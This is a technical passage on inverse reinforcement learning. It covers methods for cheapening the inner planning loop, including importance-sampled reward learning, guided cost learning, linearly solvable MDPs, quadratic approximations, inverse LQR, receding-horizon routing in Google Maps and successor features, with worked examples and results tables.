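Measurements on simulated robots are less extreme. In *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, Wu and Choudhury (2024) ran a standard maximum entropy IRL algorithm on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each iteration used 5,000 interactions to improve the policy and another 10,000 to collect trajectories for the reward update. The table shows how many iterations the algorithm needed to reach a given share of the expert's return.

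| Robot | 50% of expert | 70% of expert | 90% of expert | Interactions to reach 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 84 | 126 | more than 200 | 1.9 million |
| HalfCheetah | 190 | 245 | 331 | 3.7 million |
| Walker2d | 221 | 296 | more than 438 | 4.4 million |
| Ant | 201 | 242 | more than 284 | 3.6 million |

A few million interactions are practical in a simulator. On a physical robot they would take a long time and, as Wu and Choudhury point out, could damage the robot. The algorithm already reduces these totals by training the previous policy for 5,000 more steps in each iteration instead of solving the forward problem from scratch.

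### Errors from an unfinished inner loop

The gradient of the likelihood is $\mu_E-\mu(\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the optimal policy for the current reward. If the inner loop stops early and returns a different policy $\hat\pi$, the outer loop uses $\mu_E-\mu(\hat\pi)$ instead. The gradient is then wrong by $\mu(\pi_\theta)-\mu(\hat\pi)$, the difference between the two policies' feature expectations.

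The diner from the previous section picks café A 80% of the time. Suppose the solver starts from $Q=0$ in every round and stops halfway to the correct Q-values. For a weight $\theta$, it then returns the choice probability that belongs to $\theta/2$. The outer loop raises $\theta$ until the model picks café A 80% of the time, which happens at $\theta/2=\ln4$, or $\theta\approx2.77$, twice the correct weight. The estimated gradient is now zero and the fit looks perfect, but a diner with this reward would pick café A 94% of the time.

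The error disappears if the solver instead starts each round from the previous Q-values. As $\theta$ settles down, repeated half-steps close the gap and $\theta$ converges to the correct value, $\ln4$. Zeng and colleagues prove a general version of this. The log-probability of an action is $Q-V$, so if the Q-values are off by at most $e$, the log-probabilities are off by at most $2e$. When the learner makes one policy improvement per reward update, the error in round $k$ satisfies

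$$e_k\le\gamma e_{k-1}+2L\,\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the optimal Q-values change with the weights. If the weights keep moving by $\delta$ per round, the bound levels off at $2L\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so the reward has to change slowly for the policy to keep up. Single-loop methods rely on this. The proof assumes that the learner can compute each policy's Q-function exactly, which is rarely possible in large problems.

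More rounds don't fix some failures of the solver. Suppose the expert walks down a long corridor to a charging dock that the solver never finds. The expert's count for the dock is always higher than the policy's, so the weight on the dock rises in every round. If other features describe places along the corridor, their weights rise too, until this solver can follow the rewards along the corridor. The final reward function then rewards walking down the corridor, although the expert may have cared only about the dock. A better planner given the same reward function might linger in the corridor.

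Using an unfinished solver amounts to assuming that the expert plans as badly as the solver does. The estimated reward may be right if the expert has the same limitations, but otherwise it compensates for mistakes the expert never made. We can't tell which is the case from behaviour alone. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) gives the extreme example of an agent that maximizes a reward $r^*$ and behaves exactly like one that minimizes $-r^*$. The paper's remedy is to start from a planner trained to be optimal and fine-tune it, which assumes that the expert is nearly optimal.

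An unfinished policy can also slow down the inner loop. Wu and Choudhury use Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a Q-function and a separate policy together. The Q-function's training targets depend on the action the policy would take next. If the policy lags behind, the targets are too low even in states the expert visits, and the policy then learns from a less accurate Q-function.

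Economists have studied the same problem in models that infer consumers' tastes from market shares. Estimating these models also involves an inner loop, which stops when successive iterates differ by less than a chosen tolerance. *Improving the Numerical Performance of Static and Dynamic Aggregate Discrete Choice* (Dubé, Fox and Su, 2012) proves that the resulting error carries over into the outer objective and its gradient, scaled by $L/(1-L)$, where each inner step reduces the error to at most $L$ times its previous size. For soft value iteration, $L=\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, stopping when the Q-values change by less than 0.001 can leave them off by almost 0.1.

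The errors caused by a loose inner tolerance can also be hard to detect. The noisy gradient may keep the outer optimizer from converging. The researcher may then loosen the outer tolerance as well, and the optimizer stops at a point that isn't an optimum. In one experiment by Dubé and colleagues, runs from different starting points all ended near the same wrong estimate, so the usual check of restarting the search from several places would not have caught the mistake.

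### Has imitation become a harder problem?

In computer science, a reduction solves one problem by calling a solver for another, which normally makes sense when the second problem is easier. Swamy and colleagues argue that IRL does the opposite, because it turns the relatively easy problem of imitating an expert into repeatedly solving a hard reinforcement learning problem. Behavioural cloning solves the tree with one demonstration of 20 actions and no interactions, since the environment is deterministic and a learner that copies the expert never leaves the path. The nested loop needs millions of interactions because it uses the demonstration only to choose the reward, and then searches for the path from scratch.

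One objection is that the theorem describes a worst case. If each correct turn also earned a small reward, the learner could find the path one step at a time in at most about 40 episodes. Given the transition rule, it could find the path without any interactions, in a single backward pass over the tree's two million nodes. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that fast planners exist for some problems. They also note that a good set of starting states can greatly reduce the exploration needed, and expert resets use the demonstrations to provide one.

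This reply is correct that the exponential bound isn't a good guide to a typical robotics task. It is a weaker defence of the nested loop in general, because the inner loop optimizes candidate rewards rather than the true one, and a task with frequent rewards doesn't guarantee that every candidate will be easy to optimize. The MuJoCo experiments took millions of interactions even without a worst-case tree.

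The inner loop also solves a harder problem than imitation requires. Swamy and colleagues show that the policy player in the dual form needs only an expert-competitive policy for each reward, not a best response. Suppose each policy is at most $\epsilon$ worse than the expert under the reward of its round. The reward player's average payoff is then at most $\epsilon$. If its average regret is $R$, no fixed reward would have given it an average payoff above $\epsilon+R$, so a random mixture of the policies is at most $\epsilon+R$ worse than the expert under every reward in the class.

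For the tree, this removes almost all of the work. If a candidate reward is at any leaf other than the expert's, the expert earns nothing, so every policy is expert-competitive. The learner has to reach a particular leaf only when the reward is at the expert's leaf, and the demonstration shows how to get there.

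## Reweighting sampled trajectories instead of planning

The outer loop uses the planner only to compute the expected features of the softmax policy under the current reward weights. Importance sampling can estimate these from trajectories drawn from another distribution, by giving more weight to those that are more likely under the softmax policy than under the distribution they came from. A learner can therefore record a batch of trajectories once and reuse it for every reward.

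### Relative entropy IRL

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea for learners that don't know the transition rule. It starts from a baseline policy, for example one that acts uniformly at random. Write $Q(\tau)$ for the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under the baseline and $\phi(\tau)$ for the trajectory's discounted feature totals. The algorithm looks for the distribution $P$ over trajectories that stays closest to the baseline while matching the expert's features:

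$$\min_P\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big|\sum_\tau P(\tau)\phi_i(\tau)-\mu_{E,i}\Big|\le\varepsilon_i\ \text{ for every feature } i.$$

The quantity on the left is the relative entropy, which is zero when $P=Q$ and positive otherwise. The tolerances $\varepsilon_i$ allow for sampling error in the expert's averages.

To solve the problem, attach a multiplier $\theta_i$ to each feature constraint and a multiplier $\eta$ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

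$$\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}+1-\theta^\top\phi(\tau)+\eta=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P_\theta(\tau)=\frac{Q(\tau)\exp(\theta^\top\phi(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}.$$

The partition function $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerator over all trajectories. As in moment matching, the multipliers are the reward weights. The best weights maximize $\theta^\top\mu_E-\ln Z(\theta)-\sum_i\varepsilon_i|\theta_i|$. The gradient of this objective is the expert's features minus those of $P_\theta$, with a small correction for the tolerances.

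The features of $P_\theta$ are a sum over every possible trajectory, so Boularias and colleagues estimate them from $N$ trajectories recorded with some sampling policy $b$. The probability of a trajectory splits into a factor $D(\tau)$ for the starting state and the transitions, and a factor for the actions. Call the action factor $U(\tau)$ for the baseline and $b(\tau)$ for the sampling policy. The importance weight is the probability under $P_\theta$ divided by the probability under the sampler:

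$$\frac{P_\theta(\tau)}{D(\tau)\,b(\tau)}=\frac{D(\tau)\,U(\tau)\exp(\theta^\top\phi(\tau))}{Z(\theta)\,D(\tau)\,b(\tau)}=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\cdot\frac{U(\tau)}{b(\tau)}\exp(\theta^\top\phi(\tau)).$$

The unknown dynamics cancel. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes $Z(\theta)$ as well, so with $w_j=\frac{U(\tau_j)}{b(\tau_j)}\exp(\theta^\top\phi(\tau_j))$ the sampled gradient is

$$\mu_{E,i}-\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\phi_i(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}-\operatorname{sign}(\theta_i)\,\varepsilon_i.$$

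Each gradient step is now a pass over stored numbers. For 1,000 trajectories with 290 features each, a step takes about 580,000 multiplications, regardless of how many states the environment has.

Suppose the diner who chooses a café and then a dish chooses at random for 100 days and takes each of the four paths 25 times. At the final reward, the paths' importance weights are the same exponentials as before, 6, 2, 1 and 1, so café A gets 80% of the total weight and soup there gets 60%. At the starting point, $\theta=\ln4$ and $w=0$, the weights are 4, 4, 1 and 1, so café A still gets 80% but soup there gets 40%. Reweighting the same 100 days therefore gives the same results as the soft Bellman equation in both cases, without the learner having to solve it.

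This agreement requires deterministic transitions and no discounting. When transitions are random, the exponential also reweights chance outcomes. Suppose an agent can take 0 for certain or toss a fair coin for +2 or −2. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so the softmax policy takes it half the time. Under $P_\theta$ with a uniform baseline, the agent gambles 79% of the time and wins 98% of those gambles. No policy can win that often, because the agent doesn't control the coin. A reward fitted to $P_\theta$ will therefore be somewhat wrong when transitions are random, even with unlimited samples.

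The choice of baseline also affects the reward. If the baseline already picks café A as often as the diner does, the weight on café A is zero, because the reward only captures how the diner's choices differ from the baseline's.

### Tests on a racetrack, a grid and a toy

Boularias and colleagues compared their method with two other IRL algorithms. One was maximum entropy IRL with a transition rule estimated from sampled trajectories. The other was maximum margin planning, which solves a forward problem at every step, here by reinforcement learning. On the first two tasks below, they computed the optimal policy for each learned reward using the true transition rule, so the scores measured the quality of the learned reward, not of a later policy search.

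The first task was a simulated racetrack with 5,100 combinations of position and velocity. Attempts to change speed succeeded 90% of the time at low speed and 20% at high speed. With ten demonstrations of 40 steps each and samples from a uniformly random policy, relative entropy IRL learned a reward that led to nearly optimal driving. Maximum entropy IRL did equally well, but it was given the list of possible next states and only had to estimate the success probability. Maximum margin planning did worse because the forward problems it had to solve repeatedly needed far more samples.

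The second task was a 50 × 50 grid with a goal in one corner, random penalties elsewhere and moves that failed 30% of the time. The estimated transition rule was so inaccurate that maximum entropy IRL missed the reward at the goal. Relative entropy IRL found a reward similar to the true one from ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories. At 100 steps each, those random trajectories could visit at most 1,000 of the 2,500 cells, so they can't have given an accurate estimate of $P_\theta$. The method may have worked anyway because good policies only required the reward weights to be roughly in the right proportion.

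The third was ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. The researchers recorded 17 human movements and used ten as demonstrations, with 290 features. After 1,000 sampled trajectories, policies trained on the learned reward caught the ball every time. Each policy search started from one of the other seven human movements, altered slightly so that the ball missed, so the reward only had to guide the search from a near miss to a catch.

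### Why the weights fail on long trajectories

The estimate is good only if the sampling policy and the policy for the current reward (the target) often produce the same trajectories. A trajectory's weight is the product over its steps of $\rho_t$, the probability of the chosen action under the target divided by its probability under the sampler. Under the sampler, $\rho_t$ averages 1, and its second moment, the average of $\rho_t^2$, is 1 if the two policies agree and larger otherwise. When the steps are independent, the weight's second moment is the product of the second moments of the steps.

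Suppose the sampler chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the target picks the first with probability 0.658. The ratio $\rho_t$ is then 1.316 or 0.684, and its second moment is $(1.316^2+0.684^2)/2=1.1$. Over 100 steps, the second moment of the weight is $1.1^{100}\approx13{,}800$. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of samples by this figure gives the number of direct samples from the target that would be equally informative, so a million sampled trajectories are equivalent to about 73 drawn from the target.

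About 90% of the target's trajectories contain the first action at least 60 times, but fewer than 3% of the sampler's do, so most of the estimate comes from roughly 28 trajectories in a batch of 1,000. About half of the target's trajectories contain the first action at least 66 times, and the batch will have about one of those. Over 40 steps, the length of the racetrack demonstrations, the second moment is only 45, which helps to explain why a random sampler was good enough there.

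Reweighting can't estimate how often an event occurs if the event never appears in the samples. In the tree from the previous section, a random policy reaches the expert's leaf about once in a million episodes. If the batch doesn't include that leaf, its estimated frequency is zero whatever the reward, so its reward weight keeps rising, as it did for the charging dock that the solver never found. Importance sampling removes the repeated planning, but the learner still has to explore.

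### Sampling near the demonstrations

A natural response is to sample where the expert went. The path-integral IRL algorithm of Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, does this for robot arms. It generates variations around each demonstration and looks for a reward that makes the demonstration better than its neighbours. In the form that Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, give, it maximizes

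$$\sum_i\log\frac{\exp(\theta^\top\phi(\tau_i))}{\sum_s\exp(\theta^\top\phi(\tau_{i,s}))},$$

where $\tau_i$ is a demonstration and $\tau_{i,s}$ are the samples around it. The noise is Gaussian, with a covariance chosen to keep the motions smooth. The problem is convex, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights removes features that contribute little. The demonstrations only have to be better than similar motions, so the expert need not have found the best motion overall.

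Mainprice and colleagues used the method to predict how people reach for objects while assembling something together. Their model of the body had 23 joints and represented each reach, which lasted about a second, as 100 successive postures. A grid over such motions is infeasible, but sampling around a recorded one is easy. In most cases, predictions made with the learned reward were better than those of the baseline methods.

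The formula does not divide by the sampling probability. In the terms of relative entropy IRL, this omission makes the sampler the baseline, so the fitted reward reflects only how the demonstrations differ from the samples. For example, if the demonstrations have variance 1 along one coordinate and the samples have variance 2 around the same centre, the correct reward is $-x^2/2$, since its exponential is a bell curve with variance 1. The unweighted fit gives $-x^2/4$, which on its own corresponds to a variance of 2. If the sampler matched the demonstrations exactly, the fitted reward would be zero everywhere.

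### Guided cost learning

The ideal sampler for a given reward draws each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which makes all the weights equal. With deterministic transitions, the softmax policy does this, so finding the ideal sampler means solving the forward problem. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces*, had already reintroduced some planning by computing the best trajectory for the current reward in each round and adding it to the samples.

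*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) improves the sampler gradually while learning a cost, or negative reward, represented by a neural network. In each round, the robot performs a few trajectories with its current policy, and these are added to a pool. The algorithm updates the cost using the whole pool, then improves the policy for the new cost, limiting how far the policy may move. The pool mixes samples from many policies $q_1,\dots,q_k$, so the denominator of each trajectory's weight is their average density, $\frac1k\sum_\kappa q_\kappa(\tau)$. If any of these policies often produces a trajectory, that trajectory can't receive an enormous weight just because the others rarely produce it.

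The policy improvement is a partial inner loop. Finn and colleagues describe cost learning as nested inside policy search, but every round still uses interactions to work on the forward problem. The importance weights fix an error from the previous section, where a solver that stopped halfway led the outer loop to twice the correct reward for café A. At the correct reward, $\theta=\ln4$, that solver picks café A two thirds of the time. Importance sampling counts each of those visits twice as much as a visit to café B, which gives the correct 80%, so the outer loop stops at $\ln4$.

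This correction requires a policy that stays fairly close to the target. If policy improvement reduces the second moment per step from 1.1 to 1.01, the second moment over 100 steps falls from 13,800 to 2.7. Finn and colleagues also ran into the missing-event problem, finding that the cost objective often became unbounded in small batches unless they added demonstrations to the samples.

They checked the weights on a simulated point mass whose true trajectory distribution they knew. With the weights, the method came close to the true mean and variance. Without them, it recovered a similar mean but greatly overestimated the variance, as expected from the Gaussian example.

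The robot experiments used a PR2, a research robot with two arms. People gave 20 to 30 demonstrations per task by moving the robot's arm. The robot had to place a plate in a rack in one task and pour almonds into a cup, which it located by camera, in the other. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, drew its samples from a fixed distribution and used at least as many samples as guided cost learning. For pouring, the success rate is the share of almonds that landed in the cup.

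| Task and cost function | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained along with the cost | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine function | 0% | 0% | – |

In 2016, this was strong evidence that adapting the sampler matters on a real robot, but weaker evidence that the method finds a good reward. On the pouring task, a new policy trained on the finished cost function did much worse than the policy trained while that function was being learned. Finn and colleagues conclude that the learned cost functions tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost function. That gives up the main benefit of IRL, a reward that remains useful in new conditions. Adversarial IRL, covered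 in the section on single-loop optimization, also alternates between small updates to a policy and a reward.

### Sampling in recent work

Robotics researchers still use sampled trajectories, but a planner now generates some of them. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, argue that samples near the demonstrations may contain too few informative mistakes. In each round, their method computes an optimal trajectory for the current cost and adjusts the cost weights only if the new trajectory comes closer to the demonstration. They compared it with Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method and an early version of path-integral IRL on a simulated seven-joint arm reaching past four boxes.

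| Method | Trajectories sampled | Time | True cost of the resulting motion, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-integral IRL | 20 | 100 seconds | 42 times (did not reach the target) |
| Aghasadeghi and Bretl | 55 | 51 seconds | 1.18 times |
| Mehrdad and colleagues | 14 | 22 seconds | 1.14 times |

In its early rounds, the new method planned straight through the boxes, which showed that the cost had to penalize collisions. But the method needs a model of the dynamics and a fast solver, both of which relative entropy IRL was designed to avoid. The researchers wrote all three implementations and warn that the timings depend on those implementations. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the method to human arm movements, with cost weights that change during the movement.

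Learned samplers are still used. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on guided cost learning and estimates the partition function with samples from the current policy. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) treats the partition function as too difficult to estimate and instead trains a model to infer the expert's goal directly from a demonstration.

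In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the weighted gradient of guided cost learning to language models. They learn a process reward, which scores every token (a word or part of a word) in a chain of reasoning, not just the final answer. Language suits importance sampling in one respect, because the dynamics are known (each new state is the previous text plus one token) and the model gives the exact probability of every token it generates.

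The difficulty is that a response can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Wu and colleagues calculate the weights as logarithms and normalize them within each batch, which prevents numerical overflow but doesn't spread the weight more evenly. If the log-weights of two responses differ by 10, one response counts about 22,000 times as much as the other, and log-weights summed over hundreds of tokens can easily differ by more than 10. As in guided cost learning, the policy trains alongside the reward, which should make the weights more even. The training procedure also checks final answers and calculates importance weights for the responses that fail, so it uses more information than the demonstrations alone. Wu and colleagues report better results than earlier process-reward methods on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, using models with 3 and 4 billion parameters.

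## Cheaper and reusable planners for the inner loop

Reweighted samples can replace planning only while they resemble the behaviour that the current reward would produce. Another approach still solves the forward problem but makes it easier. If the dynamics have a suitable structure, the learner can recover the reward from a formula or a single convex program.

### Linearly solvable problems

*Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) uses a model in which the agent chooses the probabilities of the next states directly. If the agent does nothing, the state follows the passive dynamics $p(s'\mid s)$. The agent can replace these with any distribution $\pi(s'\mid s)$ over the same next states. Each state it visits has a cost $q(s)$, and changing the dynamics adds a cost equal to the relative entropy between $\pi$ and $p$.

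Let $v(s)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $s$ to the end of the episode, and write $z(s)=e^{-v(s)}$. The optimal choice and the Bellman equation are then

$$\pi(s'\mid s)=\frac{p(s'\mid s)\,z(s')}{\sum_{s''}p(s''\mid s)\,z(s'')},\qquad z(s)=e^{-q(s)}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)\,z(s').$$

The Bellman equation is linear in $z$, so one system of linear equations solves the forward problem. The inverse problem doesn't even need that. The probability of each observed transition depends only on $v$ and the passive dynamics, and the log-likelihood is concave in $v$. After fitting $v$, the learner gets the cost from the formula

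$$q(s)=v(s)+\log\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)\,e^{-v(s')}.$$

In the example of the diner who chooses a café and then a dish, this takes only a few lines. Let the passive dynamics be a uniformly random choice at each step. She picks café A 80% of the time, so $z$ is four times as large at café A as at café B. She orders soup there 75% of the time, so $z$ is three times as large for soup as for the other dish. As before, the other three dishes and café B have reward 0, so each has $z=1$. Soup then has $z=3$ and café A has $z=4$. The average $z$ over the dishes at café A is 2, so $4=2e^{-q}$, where $-q$ is the café's reward. The rewards are therefore $\ln2$ for café A and $\ln3$ for soup, the same values that the nested loop approached over many rounds.

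The method is fast because it fits the value $v$ instead of the cost $q$. Dvijotham and Todorov also derive a version that fits $q$, which has to solve the forward problem at every step, and they show that maximum entropy IRL is this version with uniform passive dynamics. On grid worlds, the two versions gave the same result, but fitting $v$ was about 20 times faster. The data came from an ordinary MDP, so the model was slightly wrong. The inferred policy's cost was 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it on a grid of size 40.

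In these tests, the algorithms received the expert's exact visit frequencies, which is equivalent to having infinite data. In a pendulum task with 12,000 observed transitions, fitting a separate value for every grid cell worked poorly. Fitting ten smooth basis functions, whose positions and shapes the algorithm adapted, produced a good value function.

The main restriction for physical systems is that noise and controls must act in the same subspace (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012, *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*). Random errors in a motor's torque satisfy this condition, but a gust violates it if it pushes the system in a direction that no motor can.

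The method also needs features that describe values instead of costs. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, object that good value features are hard to construct and don't carry over to other domains. Dvijotham and Todorov had argued that nested methods need such features too, because solving a large forward problem requires an approximate value function. They have a fair point about the effort, but value features still make it harder to keep the reward simple. The value of a junction depends on where the driver is going, while the cost of a toll doesn't, so a simple family of value functions can imply complicated costs.

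### A quadratic approximation around the demonstrations

Levine and Koltun keep the reward features and ignore everything far from the demonstrations. They assume deterministic dynamics, a fixed horizon and continuous actions. Let $u$ be the whole sequence of actions and $r(u)$ its total reward. Under the maximum entropy model, the demonstration has probability density $e^{r(u)}/\int e^{r(\tilde u)}\,d\tilde u$, and the integral over all action sequences is the expensive part. Path-integral IRL estimates it from samples near the demonstration. Levine and Koltun instead replace $r$ with its second-order Taylor expansion around the demonstration. This makes the integrand Gaussian, so the integral has a closed form:

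$$\log p(u)\approx\tfrac12\,g^\top H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|-H|-\tfrac d2\log2\pi.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the actions, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $d$ is the number of action variables. Near a peak, $H$ is negative definite, so the first term penalizes any remaining slope and the second favours strong curvature. The best-fitting reward therefore has a sharp peak close to the demonstration.

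When the reward is quadratic, the approximation is exact. Suppose the demonstrations have variance 1 around zero and the reward is $-kx^2/2$. Then $g=-kx$ and $H=-k$, and the average log-likelihood is $-k/2+\frac12\log k$ plus a constant. This is largest at $k=1$, the correct value. In the previous section, unweighted samples with variance 2 gave $k=1/2$.

The slowest step is solving a linear system in $H$, which takes time cubic in $d$. An arm with six joints moving for 100 steps has $d=600$, so each solution takes about 70 million operations. At the speed assumed earlier, solving this system for 200 reward updates would take 1.4 seconds, compared with 87 years for soft value iteration on a grid. Linearizing the dynamics around the demonstration makes the computation time grow only linearly with the length of the path. In Levine and Koltun's simulations, adding links to a robot arm increased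 the processing time only moderately and barely affected the quality of the reward. Maximum entropy IRL on a grid became intractable with more than two links.

Levine and Koltun's method only requires a demonstration to be better than nearby trajectories. They give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. In their navigation tests, the method converged to the right policy from such examples, while maximum entropy IRL never did, however many it received.

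The drawback is that the method learns nothing from choices between distant alternatives. If a driver takes a long road to avoid a toll, the evidence of that preference comes from comparing the two roads, not from small changes in steering along the chosen one. The features must also be differentiable, so the method is poorly suited to rewards that jump at a boundary.

The results with human drivers in a simulator were mixed. The policy learned from an aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with the driver's 158.2, but the policy learned from a tailgater averaged 97.5 km/h, compared with the driver's 115.3.

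### Linear-quadratic systems

If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, a single gain matrix $K$ gives the optimal control $u=Kx$ in every state. The state follows $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k$, and the agent minimizes the sum of $x_k^\top Qx_k+u_k^\top Ru_k$ over time. The lowest cost from state $x$ is $x^\top Px$ for some matrix $P$. For a given $Q$, finding $P$ means solving a nonlinear matrix equation, which many inverse methods do by repeatedly updating a policy or value function.

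Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, avoid these updates by first estimating the expert's gain $K$ from data. With $F=A+BK$, the conditions for the expert to be optimal are

$$(R+B^\top PB)K=-B^\top PA,\qquad P=Q+K^\top RK+F^\top PF.$$

Once $K$ is known and $R$ is chosen, both equations are linear in the unknowns $P$ and $Q$. Ng and Russell's linear program also relies on the fact that evaluating a known policy is a linear problem, although finding the best policy is not. Adding the constraints that $P$ be positive definite and $Q$ positive semidefinite gives a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software solves in one run. Unlike some iterative methods, this one doesn't need a stabilizing controller as a starting point.

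In one dimension, let $A=B=R=1$ and suppose the expert halves the error at every step, so $K=-0.5$ and $F=0.5$. The first equation gives $P=1$ and the second gives $Q=0.5$. The choice of $R$ only sets the scale here, because doubling it doubles $P$ and $Q$. With fewer independent controls than state variables, infinitely many pairs of $P$ and $Q$ fit the same expert, even for a fixed $R$.

If the estimate of $K$ is noisy, an exact solution may not exist. Nguyen and Dao therefore minimize the squared error in the first equation, subject to a matrix inequality that ensures the answer corresponds to a valid cost and a stabilizing controller. They also give a version for unknown $A$ and $B$ that uses trajectories recorded from the learner's own system. This version is exact if the data are noise-free and the inputs vary enough.

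When the learner's system differs from the expert's, the gain that reproduces the expert's motion may not be optimal for any standard quadratic cost. For example, suppose two quantities each halve at every step without control, and the control can change only the first but responds only to the second. The system is stable, but under any standard cost that makes it worthwhile to adjust the first quantity, the optimal control also responds to that quantity's current value. Nguyen and Dao solve this by adding to the cost a term that multiplies states by controls, and they prove that every stabilizing gain is then optimal for some cost.

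This makes a good fit much less informative. The larger family includes the cost $(u-Kx)^\top R(u-Kx)$, which is zero exactly when the learner applies the expert's gain $K$. Such a cost only restates the policy, and it would transfer to new dynamics no better than behavioural cloning.

### A shorter planning horizon

Road networks aren't linear-quadratic, but fast algorithms exist for finding the best route through them. Dijkstra's algorithm is much cheaper than soft value iteration, which has to account for every possible route. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, combine the two. They set $v_0(s)$ to the reward of the best route from $s$ to the destination, and then apply the soft Bellman equation $H$ times:

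$$v_h(s)=\log\sum_a\exp\big(r(s,a)+v_{h-1}(s')\big),$$

where $s'$ is the road segment that turn $a$ leads to. The resulting softmax policy describes a driver who weighs every option for the next $H$ turns and assumes the best route from there on. With $H=0$ this becomes maximum margin planning, and with unlimited $H$ it becomes maximum entropy IRL. MacGlashan and Littman had proposed a shorter horizon in 2015, but they counted no reward beyond it, which would hide a distant destination from the planner.

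At the diner's true reward, $H=0$ predicts that she always goes to café A, because the best meal is there. $H=1$ predicts that she goes there 86% of the time, and $H=2$ predicts the correct 80%. Fitting her behaviour with $H=1$ would give the café a reward of $\ln\frac43\approx0.29$ instead of $\ln2\approx0.69$. But if she thought only of the best dish when choosing a café, $H=1$ would be the right model and a longer horizon would give the wrong reward. The horizon is therefore an assumption about the expert as well as a way to save computation.

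Barnes and colleagues used a graph of 200 million road segments and trained on 110 million trips. In tests on nine metropolitan areas, a horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may weigh all the nearby options and approximate the rest of the journey. A finite horizon also avoids a numerical failure. Without discounting, the soft value sums over routes with any number of detours, and this sum can be infinite if the penalties for driving are close to zero.

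The table shows how often the predicted best route for a car exactly matched the one driven in the nine areas.

| Method | Reward model | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Linear | 45.2% |
| Receding horizon | Linear | 45.5% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Neural network plus one parameter per road segment | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | Neural network plus one parameter per road segment | 50.3% |

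Most of the improvement came from the larger reward model, which had 360 million parameters worldwide. The paper's headline gains, 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers, are relative improvements over the hand-tuned penalties. Compared with the next-best IRL method, the gains were 0.4% and 0.2%, and the significance threshold was a lenient $p<0.122$. The shorter horizon mainly improved speed. Training the global model still took 1.4 GPU-years, even though Barnes and colleagues trained regions of the world separately and compressed the graph. The compression alone made training 2.7 times faster.

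Maps are also a good example of why one might want a reward rather than just a policy. Each destination creates a new forward problem, and a table of policies for every destination would grow with the square of the number of road segments. Google can compute each segment's reward once, store it, and use a fast graph search for every request.

### One planner for many rewards

All of these methods compute a new solution for each expert. Successor features allow a learner to reuse part of the work. The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of the reward features that it expects to collect:

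$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\phi(s_{t+k})\,\Big|\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big].$$

For any reward $\theta^\top\phi(s)$, the policy's Q-function without an entropy bonus is $\theta^\top\psi^\pi(s,a)$. In the robot example, suppose the two features indicate whether the robot is in the corridor or at the dock. If its policy is to move to the dock and stay there, its successor features are (1, 9) from the corridor and (0, 10) from the dock. The policy's value from each place is the dot product of these features with the rewards of the two places, whatever those rewards are.

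This evaluates one policy, but the best policy changes with the reward. If the corridor pays more than the dock, the robot should stay in the corridor. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, cover a whole family of policies $\pi_z$, indexed by a vector $z$. They approximate the expected discounted number of future visits to each state $s'$ as

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s'),$$

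where $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data and $F$ and $B$ are neural networks. Multiplying by a reward $r(s')$ and summing over states gives

$$Q(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r,\qquad z_r=\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s').$$

Training also makes $\pi_z$ pick the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. If we set $z=z_r$, the policy therefore picks the best action according to its own Q-function, which makes it optimal. Pretraining uses no rewards, and finding a policy for a new reward afterwards only requires an average over stored states.

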